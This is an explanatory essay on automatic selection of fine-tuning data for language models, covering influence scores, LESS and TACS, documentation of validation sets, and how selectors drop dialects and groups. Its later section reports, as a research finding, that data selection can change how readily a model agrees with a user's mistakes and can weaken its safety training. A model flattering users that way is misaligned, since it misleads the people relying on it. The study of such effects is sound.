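# Documenting and Auditing Validation Sets and Automatically Selected Fine-Tuning Data

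## When a validation set chooses the training data

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset, to give it a skill or a way of behaving. A developer starts with a general language model, which has learnt from a vast body of text to continue almost any passage, and trains it on examples of the work it should do, such as questions with good answers or complaints with suitable replies. Writers use the term loosely for several ways of training a model on such examples. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) note in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* that it may refer to updating all the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), training some layers while the rest stay frozen, or training a small add-on called an adapter.

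Picking training examples by hand is slow when the collection is large, so researchers have built programs to do it. The collection is the candidate pool, the program is the selector, and the examples it keeps form the selected subset. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) divides every such method into a utility function, which gives each example a number, and a selection mechanism, which uses the numbers to decide which examples to keep. The utility function can be as simple as a length check. Targeted selectors use an influence score, which estimates how much training on one example would lower the model's error on a small set of examples that represents the wanted task. This small set is called the target validation set, though some papers call it a validation proxy or a query set.

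A hypothetical hospital wants an assistant that drafts replies to patient messages. Eight suppliers provide a candidate pool of 200,000 records, and hospital staff put together 60 patient messages, each with the reply they would want the assistant to give. A selector scores the whole pool against those 60 messages and keeps 10,000 records, or 5 per cent, and the hospital fine-tunes its model on them. These proportions are realistic. In *Let the Target Select for Itself*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) also kept 5 per cent of each pool, and they guided selection with 285 examples for a test of general knowledge, 81 for a test of reasoning and nine for multilingual question answering.

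### Three jobs for one file

Machine learning developers traditionally keep three sets of data separate. They train the model on the training set, check it during development on a validation set kept out of training, and hold back the test set until the end to estimate how the finished model does on examples that played no part in making it. They need both a validation set and a test set because repeated checking makes the validation score less reliable. A developer who tries fifty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best validation score has partly picked the luckiest version, and only fresh examples will show how much of the score was luck.

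Developers traditionally use validation data to tune training settings that the model cannot learn for itself, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. They try several values and keep the one with the lowest validation error.

Developers also use validation data to decide when to stop training. Validation error usually falls for a while, then rises as the model starts to memorise its training examples, so the developer stops near the low point. Developers can also use validation data to decide whether to release a model. For example, the hospital might refuse to launch any assistant that gives a bad reply to more than three of the 60 messages.

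A larger validation set gives a steadier score for tuning a model and deciding when to stop training. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses a validation split of about 308,000 examples, roughly a tenth of the Natural Instructions collection. Each task is entirely in training or entirely in validation, so the score reflects tasks the model was not trained on. Most people in the field picture a file like this when they hear "validation set", and it is far larger than a set of nine examples.

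Using a validation set to choose training examples is a newer practice. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025) describe their method in *Train on Validation (ToV)* as inverting the usual roles of the training and validation sets. They measure the model's error on the examples in the pool, train the model briefly on the validation set, measure the error again, and favour the examples on which the model's predictions changed most. In their experiments, they used 1,024 validation examples to choose up to 8,192 training examples from a pool of 36,864, then evaluated the result on a separate test set of 10,000 examples.

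The same file can be used to select training data, choose training settings and test the final model. In an image experiment, Yang and colleagues used 100 photographs of cats and dogs to guide the selection, and a held-out part of the same 100 to choose the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data. They used separate images only for the test.

### From measuring the model to shaping it

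Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, write the problem down in a form that shows what has changed. A developer would like the subset that gives the lowest error on the target task as a whole. Nobody can compute that, because the developer has only a sample of the task. So the sample takes the task's place:

$$\hat{S} = \arg\min_{S \subseteq D,\ |S| = B} \ \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\theta_S; q_j)$$

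Here D is the candidate pool, B is the number of examples to keep, and θ_S is the model after training on the subset S. Each q_j is one of the M validation examples, and ℓ is the model's error on it. Practical selectors approximate this minimum because trying every subset is infeasible. The target task no longer appears in the formula. For the hospital, M is 60, so each message carries a sixtieth of the weight, and if six of the model replies are curt, a tenth of the objective rewards curtness.

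A validation set can influence a model far less through tuning than through data selection. For their language-model runs, Yang and colleagues tried five learning rates and four training lengths, so they used the validation data to choose one of 20 combinations. The hospital's selector chooses 10,000 records out of 200,000, and the number of possible sets has more than 17,000 digits.

The file also becomes less useful for measuring the model once it has been used to choose the training data. Nayak and colleagues sorted candidates into ten bands by their distance from the validation set, took 500 examples from each band, and trained a model on each batch. When they measured distance with gradients (the directions in which an example would push the model's parameters), validation error rose steadily from the nearest band to the farthest, so the selection did steer the model toward the validation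 set. Yet in the nearest band, a simpler distance measure based on an off-the-shelf text encoder gave better test results on four of five tasks, despite much higher validation error. A low error on the hospital's 60 messages would mostly confirm that the selector had found records resembling them.

A separate test set partly fixes this, because it exposes a model that has fitted the quirks of 60 particular messages. It will not expose a gap that both sets share, and such gaps are common because developers often draw both sets from the same source. Jain and colleagues sampled their validation and test sets from one dataset, which is sound practice for comparing selectors. If the hospital did the same, and its source held only messages from adults writing in fluent English, the test score could be excellent even if the assistant failed everyone else. Selection can make such gaps worse. *Towards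 Efficient Threat Intelligence Instruction Tuning* (2026), which applies targeted selection to the analysis of cyberattacks, repeats a warning from Dai and colleagues that choosing by influence scores alone tends to favour some tasks and neglect other abilities.

How much the choice of training data matters to performance is less settled than the enthusiasm for selectors suggests. Nayak and colleagues tried budgets from 500 to 10,000 examples and found that random draws from the pool often matched or beat popular selectors, especially at the larger budgets. The hospital's budget is at the top of that range, so it would be wise to train a second model on 10,000 random records. If that model does equally well, the hospital has taken on the risks of a steering file without improving performance. Equal scores would not prove that the two models behave alike, though, since two assistants can score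 the same on factual accuracy even if one of them is rude.

The selected subset also depends on the selector's reference path, the series of model checkpoints at which it computes its scores. Yang and colleagues show that changing this path can produce very different subsets from the same pool and validation set. Explaining a selected subset therefore requires records of the run as well as of the 60 messages.

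### A warning without a test

In their broader impacts statement, Yang and colleagues warn that their method inherits the values of the validation proxy, so selection may reinforce any biased or harmful behaviour the proxy encodes. They add that the method's efficiency could also help people build models for disinformation or surveillance. They propose to "treat the validation proxy as a governance artifact" by documenting where it came from and auditing the selected subset before training on it.

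The paper gives the warning and the remedy one sentence each and tests neither. In a corruption test reported in the appendices, the researchers randomly changed 40 per cent of the labels on a candidate pool of 10,000 images and left the validation labels clean. About 80 per cent of the 500 images their selector kept had correct labels, against 41 per cent for LESS, an older selector whose reference path depends on the pool. They did not run the reverse experiment, with a clean pool and a skewed or toxic validation set.

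The result is still indirectly relevant to the warning. A selector that follows a clean validation set closely enough to filter bad examples out of a dirty pool would presumably follow a dirty validation set just as closely. This is an inference, and random label errors are a poor proxy for prejudice or bad medical advice. The paper comes closest to the warning in its limitations section, which says that a validation set that is too small or too noisy will misdirect the selector, and that curation must then be improved before the scoring method. That passage is about accuracy, though, and a validation set can be large, clean and consistent but still biased.

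Yang and colleagues also credit selection with leaving a transparent record of which examples the method rated as useful for a given target. This is an advantage over a dataset assembled from memory and habit. But a reader cannot learn from a ranked list of record numbers what the records contain, who wrote them, or why these 60 messages and no others served as the standard.

### What a governance artifact demands

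Credo AI's *governance artifact*, a glossary entry from a vendor of AI-governance software, defines the term as one structured record that brings important information together for review and should change as the system changes. Even a tidy spreadsheet would meet that definition. The proposal has force only if the term means a document or dataset that is versioned, approved by a named person and open to audit, because decisions depend on it. For the hospital's 60 messages, this stricter definition leads to five requirements.

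The file needs a named owner who is responsible for its contents. Without one, complaints about the assistant's tone go to the engineers, who did not write the messages.

A validation set needs versioning. If a nurse improves five replies in March, a model that the hospital fine-tuned in February was still trained on data selected using the old wording, so an investigator needs that wording. The hospital can change the file as often as it likes, provided it saves each change as a new version and keeps the earlier ones.

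Approval has to come before the selector runs and cover both the text and how it will be used. A doctor who approved 60 messages as a spot check has not approved them as the pattern for selecting 10,000 training records, and may well object to that use.

The retention period should last at least as long as any model that depends on the file stays in service, plus extra time for late complaints. Finally, a right of inspection states who may open the file and on what conditions. These conditions need care here because patient messages contain health details.

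Two further documents should accompany the validation set. A provenance record states where data came from, who made or changed it, and on what terms others may use it. A selection manifest lists the inputs, settings, scores and outcome of one selection run.

### Who wants the records

The eight data suppliers want evidence that the hospital kept to their terms, and perhaps a count of how many of their records it used, if payment depends on that. They do not want rivals to read their collections. The model developer wants to be able to repeat a run and find out what went wrong in a bad one. The deployer, the organisation that offers the model to users, cares more about whether the validation set resembles those users. The invented hospital is both developer and deployer, which reduces paperwork but means that it approves its own file.

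Auditors want to check all of this independently but often cannot. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits of the plans that makers of AI medical devices submit to the US Food and Drug Administration for future changes to their models. Those audits found that submissions persistently left out technical details needed to judge the model's reliability.

The Turing Way's *Data Governance for the Machine Learning Pipeline*, a chapter in an open handbook on data science, lists the people whom data represents and those who created it among those affected by how a project handles data. Some projects give these people a practical way to get involved. The Turing Way describes "Am I In the Stack?", a website where programmers can look for their own work in The Stack, a large collection of source code, and ask for its removal from future editions.

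A patient of the hospital would need something more detailed than that. Each of the 60 messages helps choose all 10,000 training records, so a patient who wrote one has a much stronger claim to know that it is there than a patient who wrote one of the 200,000 messages in the candidate pool, whose message the selector will probably drop. Other patients will only ever receive the assistant's replies. They may appear in neither file, and would want the records to show whether any of the 60 messages came from someone like them.

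## How selectors turn a few validation examples into a training subset

To compare the hospital's 60 messages with 200,000 records, a selector has to turn each message and record into numbers. Most targeted selectors use gradients, and the comparison uses a short piece of calculus. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used this calculus to develop TracIn, a method that traces a model's prediction back to the training examples that shaped it.

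### The influence score

A language model's error on an example is its loss, written ℓ. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each word of the wanted reply. Put all the model's parameters into one long list, θ. The gradient ∇ℓ(z; θ) is a list of the same length, and each entry is the rate at which the loss on example z would rise if that one parameter grew slightly. Training on z means moving every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

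$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \, \nabla \ell(z; \theta)$$

Here η is the learning rate. The step lowers the loss on z, but the hospital cares about the loss on one of its own messages, z′. Over a short enough distance any smooth curve is nearly a straight line, so the change in that second loss is roughly its slope times the distance moved:

$$\ell(z'; \theta') - \ell(z'; \theta) \approx \langle \nabla \ell(z'; \theta),\ \theta' - \theta \rangle$$

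The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Putting the first equation into the second, and flipping the sign so that a fall in loss counts as positive, gives

$$\ell(z'; \theta) - \ell(z'; \theta') \approx \eta \, \langle \nabla \ell(z'; \theta),\ \nabla \ell(z; \theta) \rangle$$

Suppose a model had only two parameters, with a gradient of (3, −1) on a hospital message and (2, 1) on a supplier's record. The inner product is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. At a learning rate of 0.01, one training step on that record should lower the loss on the message by about 0.05. For a record with the gradient (−1, 2), the inner product is −5, so one step on it should raise the loss by about 0.05.

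The parameters keep moving during training, so a record that helps early on may do nothing later. TracIn therefore adds up the inner products at several saved checkpoints:

$$\text{Inf}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \eta_i \, \langle \nabla \ell(z'; \theta_i),\ \nabla \ell(z; \theta_i) \rangle$$

where θ_i is the model after the i-th pass through the training data and η_i is the learning rate during that pass. This is the influence score in its basic form.

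The score is a fairly rough estimate. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, objects that the theory assumes training on one example at a time with the simplest kind of gradient descent, which would be far too slow in practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, adds that using only a few checkpoints may reduce accuracy. The score also estimates only the effect of single training steps. It does not show how the hospital's finished assistant would have differed without a particular record, so a high score does not prove what that record did to the model.

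### LESS

Garima and colleagues' score was useful for finding mislabelled data. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) used it to choose training data instead. But the score is computed from checkpoints of a training run, and that run requires the subset the score is supposed to find.

They get round this with a warm-up run. They train on a random 5 per cent of the pool for four passes and save a checkpoint after each. These four checkpoints are the reference path. To save computing, they train only a small adapter, which has about 135 million parameters for a model of 7 billion. When they skipped the warm-up and took gradients from the original model, the average score over three tests fell from 49.3 to 46.2, close to the 46.0 for random selection.

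At each checkpoint the program computes a gradient for every record. Storing 135 million numbers per record would be impractical, so the program compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers by multiplying it by a fixed table of random plus and minus ones, which roughly preserves the inner products between gradients. Computing the compressed gradients took 48 hours on a single graphics processor, and they filled 17.7 gigabytes. Once they are stored, choosing a subset for a new task takes less than a minute, so anyone who can supply a new validation file can quickly get a new training set.

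Xia and colleagues also change the formula in two places. Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, a training algorithm that rescales each parameter's step using a running record of earlier gradients. The selector therefore replaces the record's gradient with the step that Adam would take, written Γ. It also replaces the inner product with cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of numbers and ignores their size:

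$$\text{Inf}_{\text{Adam}}(z, V_j) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \eta_i \, \cos\big(\nabla \ell(V_j; \theta_i),\ \Gamma(z; \theta_i)\big)$$

V_j is a group of validation examples, and the selector averages their gradients first.

The cosine reduces a bias towards short replies. A record's gradient is an average over the words of its reply, and short replies tend to have larger gradients, so a plain inner product favours them. For BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, the inner product chose replies averaging 19 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a pool where random draws averaged 105. The resulting model scored 37.4, worse than the 38.9 from random selection. With the cosine, the average length rose to 101 tokens and the score to 41.5. The correction is incomplete, since for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the cosine version still chose replies averaging 15 tokens, although this may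 simply be because multiple-choice answers are short. A hospital whose 60 model replies were all two lines long would probably also get a subset of short replies.

The grouping matters too. Each test divides into subtasks, and the selector scores a record against every subtask separately and keeps the best of those scores. A record that helps with law and nothing else can therefore get in on law alone. The validation sets were tiny:

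| Test | What it covers | Subtasks | Validation examples | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 57 | 285 | 18,721 |
| BBH | Hard reasoning | 23 | 69 | 920 |
| TyDiQA | Questions in nine languages | 9 | 9 | 1,713 |

The pool held about 270,000 records from four public collections, and the selector kept the top 5 per cent, or roughly 13,500. The TyDiQA run therefore had one validation example for every 1,500 records selected, and Bengali was represented by a single question and answer.

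For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, training on the selected 5 per cent of the pool beat training on a random 5 per cent by 3.7 points on MMLU, 3.5 on TyDiQA and 2.6 on BBH. Training on the entire pool gave higher scores than the selected 5 per cent on MMLU and BBH, but a lower score on TyDiQA.

The records LESS selects need not look like the validation examples. Given that one Bengali question, a keyword-matching selector returned Bengali records for unrelated tasks, such as filling in a missing word. LESS's top choice was in English but, like the Bengali example, involved answering a question from a supplied passage. Xia and colleagues present this as a strength, and it is one for performance, but it means a reviewer cannot tell from a record's wording why the selector kept it. The researchers also looked through the lowest-scoring records, whose gradients pointed away from the validation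 set, and found no pattern that would explain the scores.

LESS also scores each record independently of the others. If a supplier sends the hospital the same record forty times, all forty copies get the same score and will probably all be selected, although the fortieth adds almost nothing to training. The selector in *Beyond Similarity* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead adds records one at a time and rejects any whose gradient conflicts with that of a record already chosen. It also replaces the average validation gradient with the principal components of the validation gradients, the few directions that account for most of the variation among the validation examples. It outscored LESS in nearly all of the paper's comparisons, but rejecting conflicts does not by itself remove duplicates, because identical records never conflict.

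### A case small enough to do by hand

In a simplified example, a hospital has three validation messages and a model with two parameters. The first parameter affects medical accuracy and the second affects courtesy. Two of the messages mainly test accuracy, and each has the gradient (1, 0). The third tests courtesy and has the gradient (0, 1). The training pool holds three records with gradients a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1). The selector ranks the records by the cosine similarity between their gradients and the average validation gradient, then keeps the top two.

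The average is (2/3, 1/3). Record c ranks first, a second and b last, so the model trains on c and a. If someone replaces one of the accuracy messages with another courtesy message, the average becomes (1/3, 2/3), b moves ahead of a, and the model trains on c and b.

| Record | Gradient | Cosine with two accuracy messages, one courtesy | Cosine with one accuracy message, two courtesy |
|---|---|---|---|
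| a | (1, 0) | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| b | (0, 1) | 0.447 | 0.894 |
| c | (1, 1) | 0.949 | 0.949 |

One edit to the validation file replaced half the training data. With 60 messages, a single edit moves the average much less and mostly affects records near the cut-off, but ten edits in the same direction can have a much larger effect.

The selection in the toy example also depends on the rule for combining scores. If the selector treats each message as its own subtask and keeps the best score, as LESS does with subtasks, then a and b both score 1 and c scores 0.707, so the selector takes a and b with or without the edit. Nayak and colleagues compared a version of this best-score rule with alternatives and found that it did consistently worse on three of five tasks. They suspect that it picks records close to only some of the validation examples. One alternative is round-robin selection, which goes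 through the validation examples in turn and picks the nearest remaining record for each. It did well at small budgets with one pool, but the advantage was not consistent when they changed the pool. Round-robin results can also depend on the order of the messages in the file. With one accuracy message and two courtesy messages, the toy selector picks a and b if the accuracy message comes first, and b and c if it comes last.

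### Training on the validation set instead

Jain and colleagues can swap the roles of the training and validation sets because an inner product comes out the same whichever list goes first. If a small step on a record lowers the loss on a message by some amount, then a step of the same size on the message lowers the loss on the record by about that amount too. Applied to a whole validation set of M messages, this gives

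$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \big[ \ell(z'_j; \theta) - \ell(z'_j; \theta_z) \big] \approx \ell(z; \theta) - \ell(z; \theta_V)$$

where θ_z is the model after a step on record z, and θ_V is the model after a step on the validation set. The left side would take 200,000 separate training steps to compute directly. The right side needs only one round of training on the 60 messages and two loss measurements per record, with no gradients for individual records.

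Train on Validation still begins with a warm-up, one pass over a base set of 4,096 records drawn at random from the pool. It then trains a copy of the model for one pass on the validation set, at a tenth of the learning rate, and measures how the probability of each word changed in every record outside the base set. After four rounds, it averages the results. These are also biased towards short records, so the method sorts the pool into ten bands by length and takes equal numbers from each.

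One of the three scoring rules they test counts the size of a change and ignores its direction. Under that rule, a brusque record could rank highly because training on courteous messages made its wording *less* likely. In their main results, only half of the selected subset comes from the top of the ranking, and the rest is drawn at random from the base set to add variety. At their largest budget of 8,192 records, the random half is the entire base set, so half the training data was never scored.

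Their method reached a lower test loss than LESS in four of five instruction-tuning experiments. Yang and colleagues later compared the two methods on accuracy, using much smaller validation sets. LESS scored higher on MMLU and TyDiQA and slightly lower on BBH. The size of the validation sets may partly explain the different results.

### A reference path without the pool

Yang and colleagues' own method is Target-Aligned Candidate Selection, or TACS. It drops the warm-up on the pool altogether. They train a very small adapter on the validation set and nothing else, save the model after the first pass (θ₁) and after the last (θ_T), and score each record by how far its loss fell in between, as a fraction of where it started:

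$$s(z) = \frac{\ell(z; \theta_1) - \ell(z; \theta_T)}{\max\{\ell(z; \theta_1),\ \varepsilon\}}$$

The constant ε only prevents division by a number close to zero. A record whose loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5 scores 0.25, and one whose loss falls from 0.8 to 0.5 scores 0.375. The second record ranks higher because its loss fell by a larger fraction of its starting value, even though the absolute drop was smaller. Scoring starts after the first pass because that pass may mostly teach the model the layout of the examples.

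A model barely moves towards the task if it makes too few passes over the validation examples, but it memorises them if it makes too many. Yang and colleagues choose the number of passes by training on two thirds of the validation set and checking whether what the model learnt carries over to the remaining third, beyond what it would share with 100 generic instruction examples. This gave two passes for MMLU and BBH and 64 for TyDiQA. The researchers acknowledge that with nine examples, and so three in each held-out part, the result can depend on how the examples are divided.

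The best evidence that the score measures something real comes from an experiment on Dolly, a public collection of 15,011 instruction examples. The researchers sorted the examples by TACS score for TyDiQA, took seven bands of 5 per cent each from different points in the ranking, and fine-tuned a model on each. Before fine-tuning, the model's F1, a score out of 100 for how closely its answers match the correct ones, was 42.0. Training on the top band raised it to 63.6, a middle band raised it to 43.8, and the bottom band lowered it to 27.3. The results followed the ranking closely but not perfectly, and the bottom band's result shows that badly chosen data can leave a model worse than no fine-tuning. However, the experiment covers only one pool and one task, and selection helps most on that task. Averaged over four pools, TACS scored 60.9 on TyDiQA, against 59.7 for LESS and 48.1 for random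 selection, but on MMLU and BBH it finished slightly below the model without fine-tuning.

TACS used 58 hours of processor time for four pools and three tasks, while LESS used 187. The difference depends on the workload, because TACS reuses one path across many pools and LESS reuses one store of gradients across many tasks.

The validation set matters more in TACS than in LESS. LESS uses the 60 messages only for the target and takes the path from a random sample of the pool, whereas TACS uses the messages for both. A quirk in the messages can therefore affect the scores through both the target and the path, with no pool data in the path to dilute it.

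### Same pool, same validation set, different subset

Yang and colleagues designed TACS after finding that the records LESS selects depend on its warm-up data. They ran LESS six times with the same pool, validation set and scoring rule, changing only the warm-up data. The 500 top-ranked records from any two runs overlapped by between 7.0 and 67.4 per cent, with a median of 42.4 per cent. Models trained on these selections scored between 57.35 and 62.57 F1 on TyDiQA, compared with 62.25 for training on the full pool.

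Two runs of the same selector on the same files, both done honestly, can therefore share less than half of their selections. How worried the hospital should be depends on how it draws its warm-up data. In a follow-up on a smaller model, the researchers compared random warm-ups with deliberately lopsided ones, for example drawn from a single source. In a pool of four sources, with BBH as the target, the top-5-per-cent lists from lopsided warm-ups overlapped by 9.7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent expected by chance. The lists from random warm-ups overlapped by 41.7 per cent. Across all the pools and tasks tested with a full-sized adapter, lists from random warm-ups overlapped by between 41 and 65 per cent, and with the smallest possible adapter the overlap rose to 85 or 90 per cent.

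These warm-ups used only 750 examples. The hospital's 5 per cent warm-up would use 10,000 records, and a larger random draw should make the selection more stable, though nobody has shown by how much for a pool like this one. If agreement stayed between 41 and 65 per cent, a second run with a different random draw would replace between 3,500 and 5,900 of the 10,000 records selected for training. Drawing the warm-up from only one of the eight suppliers could replace most of them.

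The opposite failure also occurs, when the validation set changes but the ranking hardly does. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) found this in *DeGMatch*, using pools of long worked solutions to maths problems. About 50 directions accounted for 87 to 89 per cent of the variation among the candidate gradients, whichever maths test was the target. They then tried to identify which of five tests had produced a ranking from the ranking alone. They were right 56 per cent of the time when rankings used only those 50 directions, and 71 per cent of the time when the directions were removed. Guessing would give 20 per cent, so the target did have some effect. But a developer with data like this could spend weeks perfecting a validation set and see little change in the subset. A sensible test is to run the selector with a deliberately different validation set and count how many selected records change.

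### When there is no validation set

Many selectors don't use a target. Lee and colleagues list more than thirty methods, most of which rank examples by some general measure of value. AlpaGasus uses a language model to estimate each example's quality. DEITA combines scores for quality, complexity and diversity, and IFD looks for instructions that are hard for the model to follow.

Selection without a validation set still depends on choices about what counts as a good example. AlpaGasus relies on a rating model and the instructions its developers gave that model. If the hospital replaced its 60 messages with the sentence "rate this reply from 1 to 5 for helpfulness", what the assistant learnt would depend on that sentence and on the rating model's unstated standard of helpfulness. DEITA relies on scoring models, and therefore on the data used to train them. RHO-LOSS compares each example's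 loss with that of a second model trained on held-out data, so the held-out data acts as a kind of validation set. Even a rule that uses no model affects what is learnt. In Lee and colleagues' maths experiments, taking the 10,000 longest solutions gave an average of 58.7 over eight tests, against 57.0 for LESS and 55.0 for random selection. However, it also gave the model twice as much text as LESS did, so the comparison favours it, and it would presumably teach a hospital assistant to write needlessly long replies.

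### What determines a subset

To rebuild the hospital's 10,000 records exactly, another team would need every item below, and the records of a run have to cover each of them:

1. **The candidate pool**, down to the individual record, with its duplicates. Some developers sample the pool first. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026), which reuses old gradients to make LESS cheaper, draws 5,000 examples from each of two collections, and the draw changes with the random seed, the number that starts the random generator.
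2. **The steering standard.** This is the validation set, including how its owner divided it into subtasks and, for some rules, the order of the examples. In selectors without a target it is the rating instructions, the scoring model or the rule.
3. **The text preparation**, such as the template that turns a record into a conversation and the length at which the program cuts it off. Yang and colleagues stop at 2,048 tokens, so in their setup anything later in a long record has no effect on its score.
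4. **The scoring model**, which need not be the model that the developer later trains. Xia and colleagues used Llama 2 to choose data for Mistral, a model from another company, and it worked well. When they used the much smaller Pythia models to choose data for Llama 2, the results were no better than random selection.
5. **The reference path**: the warm-up examples, the learning rate, the number of passes, the size of the adapter and the checkpoints kept. For TACS this includes the 100 generic examples that help to set the number of passes.
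6. **The features**, meaning what the selector computes for each record. With gradients, this covers which layers they come from, whether the program adjusts them for Adam, and the random table that compresses them. *LESSER* (2026), for instance, keeps existing selectors as they are and swaps in gradients from the model's output layer alone, to save computing.
7. **The scoring formula**, whether inner product, cosine or normalised fall in loss, and any correction for length.
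8. **The selection rule**, which covers how the selector combines scores across validation examples, the budget, the treatment of ties and any share that it fills at random.
9. **The random seeds** behind the warm-up draw, the order of training, the compression table and the random share.

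## How bias and unsafe behaviour pass through selection into the model

A selector can harm the people who rely on the finished model in two ways. It can drop records from people or in language varieties that are missing from its steering examples, so the model learns little about them. It can also keep records that look harmless but weaken the model's safety training, which taught it to refuse dangerous requests.

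### Who gets left out

Most of the evidence on exclusion comes from pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from billions of words of web text. Developers filter this text with programs because there is too much for people to read. These filters are often cruder than the selectors used for fine-tuning data, so findings about them may not apply to fine-tuning.

OpenAI's quality filter for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, is the closest to the hospital's selector because it also works from examples. OpenAI trained it to tell trusted texts from random web pages, then used it to pick pages that resembled the trusted texts. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description, with Wikipedia, books and popular web articles as the trusted texts. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers.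 The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas.

Each factor made a modest difference by itself. In a regression on 968 schools, a doubling of local home values was associated with a one-percentage-point increase in a school's average score, as was a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. Together, the factors explained 14 per cent of the variation between schools. Subject and style had larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and pieces with a first- or second-person pronoun scored 5 points lower than those without. Patients' messages use "I" and "you" often, so a similar filter might give them lower scores. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, so a high score did not indicate accuracy.

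Gururangan and colleagues measured scores but did not train a language model on the filtered text. They also used only one set of trusted texts, so they did not test whether a different set would have changed which schools scored well.

A filter can exclude some people's writing even if it doesn't use trusted texts. The developers of C4, a large collection of web text, deleted every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that this blocklist removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. Much of the deleted text was not obscene. In a sample of 100,000 deleted documents, about 31 per cent were in mostly sexual clusters, while other clusters dealt with medicine, science, law or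 politics.

A program assigned those dialect labels, and it makes many mistakes. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used the same program on C4 and asked three native speakers of African American Language, their name for the variety, to check a sample. The annotators found features of the variety in 45 per cent of texts where the program was 50 to 60 per cent confident, but in only 23 per cent where it was more than 90 per cent confident. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or artists' names. The removal rates that Dodge and colleagues reported therefore describe documents that the program *labelled* as African American English, and the rate for genuine examples could be higher or lower.

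The broadest test of newer filters has the same problem. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters on web text and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English. They used only texts that the program had labelled with at least 80 per cent confidence, but its confident labels in C4 were often wrong, so some of what the filters removed may have been junk. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good text, so formal reference material does not always produce this bias.

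Filters for images show similar gaps. DataComp, a research project on image datasets, starts with 12.8 billion image-caption pairs and uses a model called CLIP to keep the 30 per cent whose captions best match their images. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) found in *Who's in and who's out?* that this step discarded data about LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and was more likely to keep data about Western countries. Some groups that were already rare in the pool lost a larger share of their data than common groups did, which the researchers call exclusion amplification.

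Suppose 4 per cent of the hospital's pool, or 8,000 records, came from patients writing in a second language. Selection at the average rate would keep about 400 of them. A selector that kept them at half that rate would leave 200, and their share would fall from 4 per cent of the pool to 2 per cent of the subset. The enrichment factor is their share of the subset divided by their share of the pool, here 0.5.

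Developers chose the CLIP filter because it led to better scores on tests such as image classification, so a filter can cause this kind of exclusion and still produce good test scores. Deas and colleagues suspect something similar in language models, because the tests that guide developers' choice of pretraining data rarely contain African American Language. The connection is more direct in targeted fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues took the validation examples for LESS from standard tests, and anyone who does the same carries the gaps in those tests into the selected data.

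### What researchers have measured in fine-tuning

Direct evidence on fine-tuning selectors is thinner and mostly concerns tasks and styles of answering rather than groups of people. *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (Zeng, Yang and Yang, 2026) is the closest study. It fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on subsets of a pool of about 300,000 instruction examples, changing only the selector. The selectors chose examples at random, by high loss, by rated quality or by diversity, with budgets from 1 to 25 per cent of the pool and three runs of each. Some of the models had statistically indistinguishable task accuracy but differed sharply in how often they refused requests, how long their answers were, and how readily they agreed with a user's mistakes. The mix of attributes in the selected data predicted the direction of these changes.

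They explain this with the same calculus that gives the influence score. For one small training step, the difference in behaviour between a model trained on selected data and one trained on random data is approximately

$$\Delta \approx -\eta \, J \, (\bar{g}_{\text{selected}} - \bar{g}_{\text{random}})$$

Each ḡ is the average gradient of the examples in a subset, η is the learning rate, and J is a table of how much each behaviour changes when each parameter changes. A test of one task measures only some of those behaviours. In a model with one parameter for medical accuracy and one for courtesy, two subsets might have the average gradients (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). Training moves parameters against the gradient, so both subsets raise the accuracy parameter equally. The first subset also raises the courtesy parameter and the second lowers it, but the two trained models would get the same score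 on an accuracy test.

None of these selectors used a target validation set, so the study shows that selection can change a model's manner of responding, but not that a validation set controls the change. The hospital still has a reason to test its assistant's tone and refusals separately from its medical knowledge.

Selectors that do not use influence scores can also favour some tasks over others. In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025), several of these selectors, including DEITA, favoured two coding tasks and severely weakened the model on others. For influence scores, the length of the replies in the validation set may contribute to this tendency. If the hospital's example replies about appointments were much shorter than those about medication, the selector might choose data on one topic at the expense of the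 other for reasons unrelated to importance.

Selectors that use a reward model, a program trained on human ratings to score replies, may pick up the raters' preferences. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of how reward models treat African American Language, notes that little is known about who rated the examples in most reward datasets.

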